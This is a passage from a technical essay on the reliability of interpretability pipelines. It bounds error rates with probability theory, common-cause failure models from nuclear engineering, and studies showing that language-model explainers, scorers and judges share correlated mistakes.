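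Esary and colleagues prove that independent variables are always positively associated. They also prove that if we start from positively associated variables and compute new quantities that never go down when one of the originals goes up, the new quantities are positively associated too. In a pipeline, the original variables are the factors that determine whether the steps succeed, such as whether the dictionary has the features this prompt needs, whether the example texts are representative, whether the language model understands the words involved, and the luck of each individual step. If these factors vary independently from one analysis to the next, and if an improvement in any of them never turns a right step into a wrong one, the product of the steps' success probabilities is a lower bound on the probability that every step is right.

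Steps are positively associated, for instance, when some prompts are easy for every step, others are hard for every step, and nothing else links the steps. In the earlier example with 80 easy and 20 hard prompts, the chain's reliability was 85%, while the product of the step reliabilities was 81%.

Esary and colleagues also treat a device that repeatedly breaks down and gets repaired, with its state at each moment depending on its state at the previous one. They show that its states over time are positively associated if the device is at least as likely to be working after a moment when it was working as after one when it was broken. A pipeline in which each step uses only the previous step's output has the same structure, with steps in place of moments. In a real pipeline, a step may use several earlier outputs. The argument then needs a stronger condition, that changing any one earlier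 result from wrong to right, with the others held fixed, never lowers a later step's chance of success. Checking this for the tenth step means comparing 2⁹ = 512 combinations of earlier results, and if each step is right 95% of the time, a sample of a thousand analyses would miss nearly all of them. The case for positive association therefore has to rest mostly on understanding how the pipeline works, since data can do little more than reveal violations.

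The condition can fail when success at one step makes success at another less likely. If the software prunes lightly, it is more likely to keep the Texas feature, but it also gives the language model hundreds of extra features to sort, which may make the grouping worse. Similarly, a pipeline that keeps exactly 50 features may have only one place left for two features the claim needs. If each gets in half the time, the product of their chances is 25%, but the chance that both get in is zero. Joag-Dev and Proschan study this negative dependence in *Negative Association of Random Variables*. It arises in sampling without replacement, where each item drawn leaves one fewer place for the rest. The condition also fails when a second mistake happens to undo the first.

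I don't think anyone could tell by reasoning alone whether errors in a pipeline like that of Patel and colleagues are positively or negatively associated. Shared parts push towards a positive association, and fixed budgets push towards a negative one.

### What pairs of steps can add

Sometimes researchers have counted how often certain pairs of steps fail in the same analysis, in addition to measuring each step's error rate. Hunter (1976), in *An upper bound for the probability of a union*, showed how to use these counts to raise the lower bound on the probability that no step fails.

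The proof, as Platz gives it, starts from the tally of first errors. Consider the analyses in which step 3 is the first to go wrong. In all of them step 3 is wrong and step 2 is right, so their share is at most e₃ minus the share in which steps 2 and 3 are both wrong. We could have used step 1 instead of step 2. Doing this for every step after the first, with one earlier step chosen as its partner each time, and adding up the results gives

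P(at least one step wrong) ≤ (e₁ + … + eₙ) − (sum of P(Eᵢ and Eⱼ) over the chosen pairs)

If we draw the steps as points and the chosen pairs as lines, the lines form a spanning tree, which connects all the points without making a loop. Every spanning tree gives a valid bound, and the best bound comes from the tree whose pairs have the highest total probability of failing together. A simple algorithm finds this tree by starting with any step and repeatedly adding the pair most likely to fail together among those that link a step in the tree to one outside it.

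If ten steps each err 5% of the time and each pair of neighbouring steps fails together in 2.5% of analyses, then when one step is wrong, the next is wrong half the time. The error rates add up to 0.50, and the nine neighbouring pairs take off 9 × 0.025 = 0.225, so at most 27.5% of analyses contain an error. Knowing how often neighbouring steps fail together therefore raises the guaranteed chain reliability from 0.50 to 0.725.

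This floor can be reached exactly. Among 1,000 analyses, step 1 could be wrong in analyses 1 to 50, step 2 in 26 to 75, step 3 in 51 to 100, and so on, until step 10 is wrong in 226 to 275. Each pair of neighbouring steps is then wrong together in 25 analyses, as required, and 725 analyses contain no errors.

The ceiling on chain reliability also falls, to 0.925, because at least one of two neighbouring steps is wrong in 5 + 5 − 2.5 = 7.5% of analyses. The product, 0.60, is now outside the possible range. If each step's result also depends on the earlier steps only through the one just before it, the chain rule gives the exact reliability, which is 0.95 × (0.925/0.95)⁹, or about 0.75, only slightly above the floor.

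The gain required joint error rates for only nine of the 45 pairs that ten steps form. An unmeasured pair contributes nothing to the gain. Estimating these rates from a limited number of analyses is a separate problem.

Platz works through an example with ten events whose probabilities range from 3% to 30%. If we read the events as errors at ten steps, the error rates add up to 1.41, so the Boole–Fréchet lower bound on the probability that every step is correct is zero. The upper bound is 0.70, because the largest error rate is 30%. If we also know how likely each pair of errors is to occur together, the best spanning tree raises the lower bound to 0.082. Platz lowers the upper bound to 0.422 by choosing four of the events and subtracting all their pairwise overlaps from the sum of their probabilities. The exact probability is still unknown, but this pipeline is more likely than not to contain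 an error.

His fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to bring down a system, shows why engineers can often manage with cruder bounds. Its ten events are such combinations, and most of them are rare. The exact probability of system failure is 5.80%, while adding up the ten probabilities gives 6.31% and Hunter's method gives 6.05%. When the total is that small, the events can overlap very little, so the sum is close to the exact value. In an interpretability pipeline with ten or twenty steps, each 95% reliable, the error probabilities add up to 50% or 100%, and the sum can be far above the true probability of an error.

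Hunter's bound is not always the tightest one that the pairwise figures allow. *Graph-based upper bounds for the probability of the union of events* (Veneziani, 2008) treats finding the tightest bound as a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers routinely solve at moderate sizes. The unknowns are the probabilities of every possible pattern of right and wrong steps (1,024 patterns for ten steps). The solution makes at least one error as likely as possible while matching all the known figures. In an example with six events, Hunter's method caps the probability that at least one occurs at 0.891. The best possible cap from the same data is 0.813, and the true value is 0.674. If the events are errors in a six-step pipeline, its guaranteed reliability is 11% by Hunter's method and 19% at best, while its actual reliability is 33%. Even the best bound from complete pairwise data can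 therefore be far below the actual reliability.

Data on how often larger groups of steps fail together would narrow the gap further. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler, Karp and Ross, 2025) derives sharper bounds when the joint probabilities of groups up to some size are known. In interpretability, this data would be hard to collect. If each step had a 5% error rate and errors were independent, a given pair of steps would fail together once in 400 analyses on average, and a given trio once in 8,000. Ten steps form 120 trios, and an expert would have to check all those analyses by hand.

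### From the chain to the conclusion

If correct steps guarantee a true conclusion, the lower bound on the chain's reliability also applies to the conclusion. The conclusion can then be false only when at least one step is wrong, so its probability of being false is at most the probability that some step is wrong, which is at most the sum of the error rates. Ten steps that are each 95% reliable would give a conclusion reliability of at least 50% whatever the dependence between them, and at least 72.5% with the pairwise figures above.

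A conclusion can be true even if one of the steps is wrong. For example, the Texas claim held even though the "say capital" feature was mislabelled. The conclusion can therefore be more reliable than the weakest step, and the step reliabilities alone don't rule out a reliability of 100%.

The condition is plausible for modest claims about a single prompt. If the graph is faithful to the model, the labels and groups are right, and the intervention changes the answer as predicted, then "Gemma uses Texas to get from Dallas to Austin on this prompt" can hardly be false. It is less plausible at the last step, where the claim moves from one mechanism to the model as a whole. *ADAG*'s goals for interpreting a circuit (the part of a model's computation that matters for a given output) include finding out whether it allows generalisations about other outputs.

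We can allow for a false generalisation with one more term. Let g be the probability that every step is right and the conclusion is false anyway. Then

P(conclusion false) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + g

With ten steps that are each 95% reliable and g at 20%, the guaranteed reliability of the conclusion falls from 50% to 30%. Better dictionaries and explainers lower the other terms but not g, which may rise slightly because more analyses then reach the last step without a mistake.

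There is evidence that g can be large. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether published circuits also reproduce their models' wrong answers, and found that they often reproduced these less well than the right answers. For some of the errors, the paper traced computations that the circuit had left out, and restoring them reproduced the model's mistake. So a circuit can be a good account of how a model gets a task right but a poor account of how it does the task overall, including its errors. An analyst who finds such a circuit and writes "this is how the model does it" has claimed more than the evidence supports, even if every label and edge is right.

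*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* also cites a finding by Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025) that models checking arithmetic solutions often accepted wrong ones, because they checked whether the numbers in the text agreed with each other rather than whether the calculation was correct. Both checks give the same verdict on prompts with correct solutions, so someone who analysed only those prompts could easily conclude that the model verifies the calculation.

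In the worst case, g is as large as the chain reliability, and the guarantee disappears. The artificial task with the cue word comes close to this case. An analyst who sampled prompts with only one cue and generalised to the whole task would be wrong every time, no matter how carefully they carried out each step.

The simplest way to make g smaller is to make a narrower claim. For example, the claim that "Gemma's correct answers to these questions about state capitals go through the state" would still be true if the model reached its wrong answers differently. For broader claims, researchers would have to measure g. They could take analyses in which they have checked every step, test each general claim on prompts that the analysis didn't use, and count how often it fails. Those prompts should include ones that the model gets wrong, because a test on correct answers alone would have missed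 the shortfalls in the published circuits.

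## What happens when every step rests on the same dictionary?

A chain of ten steps, each 95% reliable, can be anywhere from 50% to 95% reliable, depending on how the steps' errors overlap. To narrow that range, we need to know why steps fail together. One likely reason is that every later step uses the same dictionary. Nuclear safety engineers have studied such shared faults, which they call common-cause failures, since the 1970s.

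### The beta-factor model

Zio (2025) shows in his lecture slides on dependent failures how much a shared part can reduce the value of backups. In his example, a system works as long as at least one of its components works, and each component fails 20% of the time. If fifteen components failed independently, the probability that all of them fail would be 0.2¹⁵, or about 3 in 100 billion. But they share a power supply that fails 1 time in 100,000, so the system fails at least that often, which is roughly 300,000 times more often than if the failures were independent. Eight components on the same supply would be almost as reliable as fifteen.

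The simplest way to include such faults in a calculation is the beta-factor model, which goes back to Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. Suppose each part fails with probability e. A fraction β of this comes from a common fault that disables every part at once, and the rest comes from faults that disable one part alone. If all these faults occur independently of one another, then for n parts

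P(all n work) = (1 − βe) × (1 − (1 − β)e)ⁿ

P(all n fail) = βe + (1 − βe) × ((1 − β)e)ⁿ

The first formula applies to a chain, where every step must be right, and the second applies to redundant checks, which miss a mistake only if they all fail.

If the error rate is 5% and β is one half, the common fault occurs in 2.5% of analyses, and each step also goes wrong by itself in 2.5%. All ten steps of a chain are then right in about 76% of analyses (0.975 × 0.975¹⁰), compared with 60% if the errors are independent. Three redundant checks all fail in about 2.5% of analyses, compared with 0.0125% (0.05³) under independence. The same dependence therefore makes the chain more reliable and a joint failure of the checks 200 times more likely.

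Both effects occur because the steps' errors overlap. In 1,000 analyses, each step is wrong in about 50, with or without a common fault. If the common fault causes half of each step's errors (β = 0.5), 25 of those 50 are the same analyses for all ten steps, so the shared errors spoil the same 25 analyses instead of a different 25 for each step. Checks that share the fault also fail in those 25 analyses, so none of them catches the mistake.

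The chain rule gives the same 76%. The first step is right 95% of the time. If it is right, the common fault can't have occurred, so each of the nine later steps is right 97.5% of the time, and 0.95 × 0.975⁹ is about 0.76.

| β | Ten-step chain is right | Three checks all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.0125% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |

The chain's reliability barely changes until β is large, but a β of 1% already makes the joint failure of three checks five times more likely. A rough estimate of β is therefore enough for judging the chain's reliability, but a researcher who relies on several checks agreeing needs a more precise one.

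A chain whose steps share a dictionary is more reliable only in comparison with a chain whose steps are equally unreliable but fail independently. Sharing a dictionary doesn't make any step more accurate, and a worse dictionary raises the error rates of all the steps that use it.

Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help much either. With a β of one half, all ten of ten checks still fail in 2.5% of analyses. But replacing one of the three checks with one that also fails 5% of the time and doesn't share the common fault means all three fail in only 0.13% of analyses. For the Dallas claim, a researcher could copy Gemma's raw activations from a prompt about Oakland into the Dallas prompt and see whether the answer changes to Sacramento. This test needs no dictionary, but it can't show that Texas is a separate middle step, because it replaces the model's representation of the city along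 with that of the state.

The beta-factor model has one parameter and assumes that a common fault hits every part, but a dictionary fault often affects only some of them. A meaningless feature can spoil a label, and perhaps a grouping, while the software still computes the graph's edges correctly. An engineer therefore has to decide first which parts belong in the same common-cause group. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes such a group as components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are alike in such things as mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. It also warns that uncertainty in this kind of modelling can lead analysts to overestimate the risk. In an interpretability pipeline, treating every step as one group would overestimate the chain's reliability, because a chain is more reliable when its failures overlap, and would underestimate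 the reliability of redundant checks.

### How often the dictionary is at fault

Kim and colleagues tried to find out how often a bad description comes from the dictionary and how often from the explainer. They used one sparse autoencoder, which splits the activations at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B (about three quarters of the way through the model) into 16,384 features. For each feature, they collected 20 passages that activate it, five from each quarter of its activation range, so that the experts would see both weak and strong activations.

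Three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each wrote a description of every feature. Each description then received three scores, so every feature had nine. The detection score tests the description on whole passages. The fuzz score measures whether the scorer can tell passages with the right words highlighted from passages with random words highlighted. The embedding score compares vectors of the description and the passages, without a scorer. Kim and colleagues took the idea from qualitative research, in which several people code the same material and their agreement counts as evidence that the coding is reliable.

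The three explainers and three scores are redundant checks. All of them depend on the same feature and on passages that the feature selects. If the feature responds to an unrelated mixture of passages, there is no correct description, and all the explainers fail together. The checks also share a language model, since Llama was both an explainer and the scorer.

Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience then looked for failures. Each worked for about two hours, in three stages. In the first stage, they compared pairs of features with similar directions to check whether the dictionary had divided one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature seemed to respond to every word beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", except "state", which activated a neighbouring feature. Each feature's description was accurate on its own, so scoring descriptions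 one at a time could not have revealed the problem.

In the second stage, the experts compared the descriptions with the passages. The third stage was to assign a cause to each inadequate description. The explainers might have missed a pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix, or a pattern in the context, such as a topic or tone. If the passages had no coherent pattern, Kim and colleagues called the feature noisy and counted this as a fault of the dictionary.

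Nobody can judge 16,384 features in two hours. Each expert gave a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on that expert's judgments assigned categories to the rest. The totals were:

| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions fit the feature | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| No coherent pattern (dictionary) | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
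| Concept split arbitrarily (dictionary) | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Explainers missed a pattern | 801 (5%) | 1,430 (9%) | 1,410 (9%) |

By this count, faults in the dictionary are five to nine times as common as the explainers' mistakes. If that is right, a better explainer or prompt would not fix most of the failures, and the remedy is to retrain the dictionary, as Kim and colleagues conclude.

They also tested whether the scores alone would have caught these features. They built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had given a final category by hand, and compared several ways of sorting them. One was a rule that replaced the experts with thresholds on the scores and on the similarity between features. The rule correctly identified 84% of the well-explained features but only 10% of the noisy ones, and it labelled 58% of the noisy ones as well explained. The experts, with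 their classifiers, identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features.

Suppose a pipeline keeps only high-scoring features, and that of 100 features, 45 are noisy and 47 have good descriptions. At the rates in the reference set, this rule would keep about 26 of the noisy features and 39 of the good ones. Noisy features would make up 40% of these 65, compared with 49% of the 92 before filtering. The true figure could well be lower, because the reference set contains many features that the software chose for being hard to classify.

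The 43 to 46% figure is also much less certain than the closeness of the three totals suggests. The experts labelled only 16, 20 and 25 features as noisy by hand, between 18% and 24% of the features they gave a final category. The higher share comes mostly from the classifiers. Neither share was estimated from a random sample, because the software mostly showed the experts typical features first and ambiguous ones later.

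The classifiers were not very accurate either. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy with macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of features assigned to it that belong there with the share of features belonging there that were assigned to it. Macro-F1 averages this over the five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A perfect match scores 1. The experts' hand labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifiers' labels between 0.23 and 0.29. The reference set is probably harder for a classifier than the dictionary as a whole, but it provides the only accuracy estimate for the roughly 16,000 labels that nobody checked.

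The three totals aren't independent confirmations. Each expert's classifier had the same design and used the same eleven numbers for each feature, which summarise the feature's scores, its activations and the agreement between the explainers. If those numbers make a certain kind of good feature look noisy, all three classifiers can make the same mistake, so the study that measures common-cause failure is also subject to it.

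The experts also disagreed mainly about how strict to be when separating well-explained features from noisy ones, the boundary that determines the 43 to 46%. One expert, who read the explainers' agreed wording before the passages, later reversed three labels. The experts and their classifiers recognised only 55 to 75% of the features labelled well-explained in the reference set, so some well-explained features may have been counted as noisy. However, one of the paper's authors decided the reference labels after reading the reasons that Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, gave for its own choices. Kim and colleagues say that the reference set reflects that author's understanding of the categories and is not independent ground truth.

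Some of the noisy features may not be faults. One possible example is the feature in Birardi and Paulo's Dallas graph whose role was to promote the word "capital". An expert who saw only the passages that activate it could easily conclude that it has no coherent pattern, because the pattern is in what comes next. Kim and colleagues accept that features of this kind may need their own category. In such cases, the fault would lie in the evidence given to the explainers and experts, and showing them the words that the feature promotes could fix it without retraining anything.

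Finally, the study covers one layer of one model and one modest-sized dictionary. It also counts every feature in that dictionary, whereas an attribution graph contains only those that matter for a prompt. If 45% of the 42 features in Patel and colleagues' Dallas graph were noisy, the explainer would have had to invent labels for about 19 of them. The share in the graph is probably lower. When Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate features from a small model, those their software had selected as important for a task were easier to interpret than randomly chosen ones. I would still treat the finding as a serious warning about score thresholds, but only as a rough estimate of how many features are noisy.

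### What the dictionary leaves out

Kim and colleagues could examine only features in the dictionary. Experts never see a concept that is missing from it altogether, and adding explainers or scores cannot reveal it.

We don't know how many concepts are missing. The largest dictionary Anthropic trained for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features and covered only activations in the middle of the model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself believed this to be orders of magnitude short of a complete set, but gave no precise account of what a complete set would be. Without that account, nobody can work out what share of concepts a dictionary covers. Researchers can only ask whether it covers the concepts a particular claim depends on.

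There is a way to measure the remainder as a whole. If h is an activation vector and Dz + c is the estimate that a sparse autoencoder makes of it, the reconstruction error is

ε = h − (Dz + c)

Even a small ε can matter, because the model's answer may depend heavily on a direction that contributes little to the activation's size. To find out, researchers have to remove ε and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

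Marks and colleagues did this with a grammatical task, choosing the verb that agrees with the subject, as in "The parents are" or "The athlete that the managers like does". They used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and Gemma-2-2B. They included each reconstruction error as a node in the graph alongside the features, then kept only the most influential nodes and set all others to their average values across the data. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the resulting circuit preserves. It is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with every node set to its average, and 1 if it does as well as the whole model.

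With the errors included, small circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma preserved most of the performance. This makes the circuits look better than they are, because a single error node stands for a whole vector of unexplained activity. So Marks and colleagues also removed the error nodes, setting them to their averages like everything else outside the circuit.

Removing the errors in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, severely disrupted the model and limited its performance. Removing the errors in the outputs of the attention and MLP layers did less damage. This makes sense because each of these outputs is only one contribution to the running total, while the residual stream carries everything the later layers will use. Since the errors were set to their averages, the model lost the part of them that varies from prompt to prompt,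 which is where information about a particular sentence would be.

Removing only a few of the most important features eliminated the models' performance on the task, even with all the errors left in place. So the errors alone aren't enough for the task, and these models don't do it well with the features alone. A graph can therefore show the right features and still omit something the model needs.

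It is unclear how far this result applies to other pipelines, because the task is narrow and both models are small. Removing the residual-stream errors also disturbs many layers at once, so small inaccuracies in each could add up to large damage. The experiment also doesn't show what ε contains. It might hold whole concepts for which the dictionary has no feature, or many slight inaccuracies in features the dictionary does have. Missing concepts would be hidden from all later steps, while slight inaccuracies would only make every step a little less reliable.

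A concept missing from the dictionary can make one claim false and leave another true. Suppose the dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had lacked the features that carry the direct link from Dallas to Austin. The graph would then have shown only the route through Texas, with some extra influence from error nodes. Even if every feature had been labelled and grouped correctly, it would have been true that Haiku uses Texas to reach Austin but false that it reaches Austin only through Texas. A second explainer, a better scorer and more careful grouping would all have supported both claims equally.

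An intervention could still expose the gap. If a researcher suppresses all the Texas features and the model still answers "Austin", something else must be producing the answer. But the researcher might reasonably suspect that the suppression was too weak, or that the group missed a few Texas features. Swapping the Texas features for California ones, which produced "Sacramento", is much more informative, because a swap based on a faulty dictionary is unlikely to produce California's capital by accident.

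Interventions are therefore a better safeguard than scores, though they still use the dictionary's directions. Ronge and colleagues argue that researchers rely heavily on steering (turning a feature up or down and watching the output) to catch wrong descriptions, because there are too many features to interpret by hand. Using open dictionaries for Llama 3.1, the team reproduced the basic steering results but found them fragile. The effect depended on the layer, the strength of the change and the context, and the team had difficulty telling features with similar themes apart. A steering test can thus fail because the description is wrong, the feature is poor, or the researcher simply chose the wrong strength.

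Another option is to train a second dictionary, which would help most with gaps that arise by chance. A second dictionary trained with the same method on the same text and layer meets most of the NRC's criteria for belonging to a common-cause group with the first, and it may well lack the same rare concepts. Varying the training text or the layer should lower β, but researchers would have to measure by how much.

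An easier precaution is to record how much of the influence in each attribution graph passes through error nodes, a share the software already calculates. When it is large, it makes sense to lower confidence in all the later steps together, because the labels, the groups and the sentence built on them are missing the same information.

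## What happens when language models write, group and grade the explanations?

A language model, like a dictionary, can spread a mistake through a pipeline. In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, one misreading by GPT-5 mini can affect the labels, the groups and the scores.

Suppose a feature responds to towns in eastern New Mexico, such as Hobbs and Clovis, and the example texts don't name the state. The explainer thinks these towns are in Texas and writes the label "towns in Texas". The scorer gets this label with ten snippets, five about these towns and five about towns in Oklahoma and Louisiana, and must pick the five that fit. If the scorer also thinks these towns are in Texas, it picks the right five and the label gets a perfect score. A scorer that knew where the towns are would find none in Texas and would have to guess, so about half of its picks would be right. The correct label, "towns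 in New Mexico", would do badly with the scorer that shares the explainer's mistake. So the score measures whether the two models read the texts in the same way.

Feature detection, one of the tests that Patel and colleagues use, could pass the wrong label even if the scorer knew the geography. The scorer gets the description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one feature that belongs to the supernode. It never sees the texts that activate the features, so "Towns in Texas" fits a group called "Texas" whatever the scorer knows about Hobbs. Because GPT-5 mini formed the groups from these descriptions, a high score mainly shows that the groups are consistent with the descriptions.

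Having a different language model grade the explanations helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the model that wrote them.

### Mistakes that different language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of *DECODE*, measured how much models' mistakes differ in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used three datasets. The first contains the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The second contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. The third contains ratings by 20 models of 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

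For the multiple-choice questions, they looked only at cases where two models were both wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. They left out the other cases because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. On HELM, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face was above chance, as were 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

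Two models that err independently can agree more often than if they picked wrong options at random, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If models that err choose the three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, two models that choose independently will agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). Some of the 60% agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. A pipeline's errors can still be correlated in that case, because a misleading set of example texts can lead every explainer and scorer towards the same wrong label.

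After adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics, models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset with consistent architecture information. According to the fitted model, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors more often than two average models, by 13.5 points on HELM and 5 points on Hugging Face. So a researcher who replaces a strong scorer with an equally strong one from another company should expect only a modest reduction in shared errors.

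Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

They also tested what happens when one model, the judge, supplies the answers that other models are graded against. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected correct answers on questions it had got wrong.

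Suppose an explainer and a scorer are each wrong about 20% of features. If their errors are independent and they make the same mistake on a third of the features they both get wrong, the scorer accepts about 7% of the explainer's mistakes (0.2 × 1/3). If their errors are correlated, so that the scorer is wrong about half of the features the explainer gets wrong, and they make the same mistake on 60% of those, the scorer accepts 30% (0.5 × 0.6).

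Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias with a different measure. It starts from the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, this share is 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). If the observed share is 91%, the models have made up half of the distance between 82% and complete agreement:

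(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Their own measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), has the same form but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. A score of zero means two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would.

Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Models more similar to the judge tended to get higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble a strong judge and also deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B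 67% of the time, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they don't think difficulty explains the trend, but they didn't establish what does.

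Both studies rely mostly on multiple-choice questions, which are rather different from the task of a scorer that reads a feature label. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether the errors of 2026 models have kept converging. If they have, a stronger scorer will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will be mistakes the explainer also makes.

### Programs written by people who never met

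In the 1970s, software engineers also hoped that independent work would make shared errors rare. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. If each of three versions fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail in the same run about three times in a million.

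The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 resulting versions on a million more tests and compared them with a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

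Of the 27 versions, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. A statistical test strongly rejected independence.

Their counts also show how well majority voting would have worked. An average version failed on 702 of the million tests. In an average group of three versions, at least two failed on about 37, so voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the failures had been independent, at least two versions would have failed on only about one test, and voting would have cut failures by a factor of more than 600. A small dependence between versions caused this gap. When one version failed, another picked at random also failed about 2% of the time, which corresponds to a β of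 about 2% in the beta-factor model.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on all 37 test cases that the second did. Knight and Leveson had revised the specification after an earlier experiment and did not think it caused the shared mistakes. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs, and programs from both universities shared them.

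The experiment used one small program, written mostly by students with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. They also say it shows only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, not that the method doesn't work. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

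### Why hard cases are enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already proved that versions of a program can fail together even if the programmers work independently. Their proof considers all the programmers who might have done the job and defines θ(x) as the share whose programs would fail on input x. θ(x) is higher for harder inputs.

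Pick two programmers at random. On a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x). Because the choice of one programmer doesn't affect the choice of the other, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

P(one given program fails) = average of θ

P(both fail) = average of θ²

Independence would require the second figure to equal the square of the first. The difference between them is

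average of θ² − (average of θ)² = variance of θ

The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. So if some inputs are harder than others, two independently written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same argument applies to language models that label features. Suppose 90% of features are easy and explainers mislabel 2% of them, while 10% are hard and explainers mislabel 32%. The overall error rate is 5% (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32). Two explainers picked at random are both wrong on 1.06% of features (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.32²), compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. The difference of 0.81 percentage points is the variance of θ. Three explainers are all wrong on 0.33% of features, compared with 0.0125% if their errors were independent. The rate of shared errors is therefore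 about 4 times the independent rate for two explainers and 26 times for three.

This is because a mistake is evidence that the feature is hard. In this example, hard features make up 10% of all features but account for 64% of the first explainer's mistakes. When the first explainer is wrong, the second therefore has a 21% chance of being wrong too, instead of 5%.

Voting still helps in the example. A majority of three explainers is wrong on about 2.5% of features, half the rate of a single explainer. But if 70% of explainers misread a feature, a majority of three gets it wrong 78% of the time, so voting makes a wrong label more likely. Most models may be wrong on the same features where a second opinion would be most valuable.

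Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population. If they come from different ones, the same steps give the covariance between the two sets of failure rates instead of the variance, and a covariance can be negative. If the explainer and the checker each find a different 10% of features hard, with the same error rates as before, they are both wrong on 0.16% of features, compared with 0.25% for independent errors. We therefore need a checker that has trouble with different features than the explainer does. Two language models trained on much the same text probably have trouble with many of the same features, and several labels from a single model are draws from an even narrower population.

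The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program, because language models have made each one cheap to write. This removes the main practical objection to N-version programming, but it doesn't affect Butler and Finelli's argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at very high reliability no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Interpretability pipelines fail more often, which at least makes it possible to count their joint failures.

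### Remembering the answer

Researchers can avoid relying on a language model's opinion by testing an automated system on circuits that human experts have already explained. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* shows how the experts' work can also become a common cause of correlated errors.

The agent in that study uses Claude Opus 4.1 and designs its own experiments. GPT-5 matches the agent's explanation of each component to one of the experts' descriptions. One of the six tasks is indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

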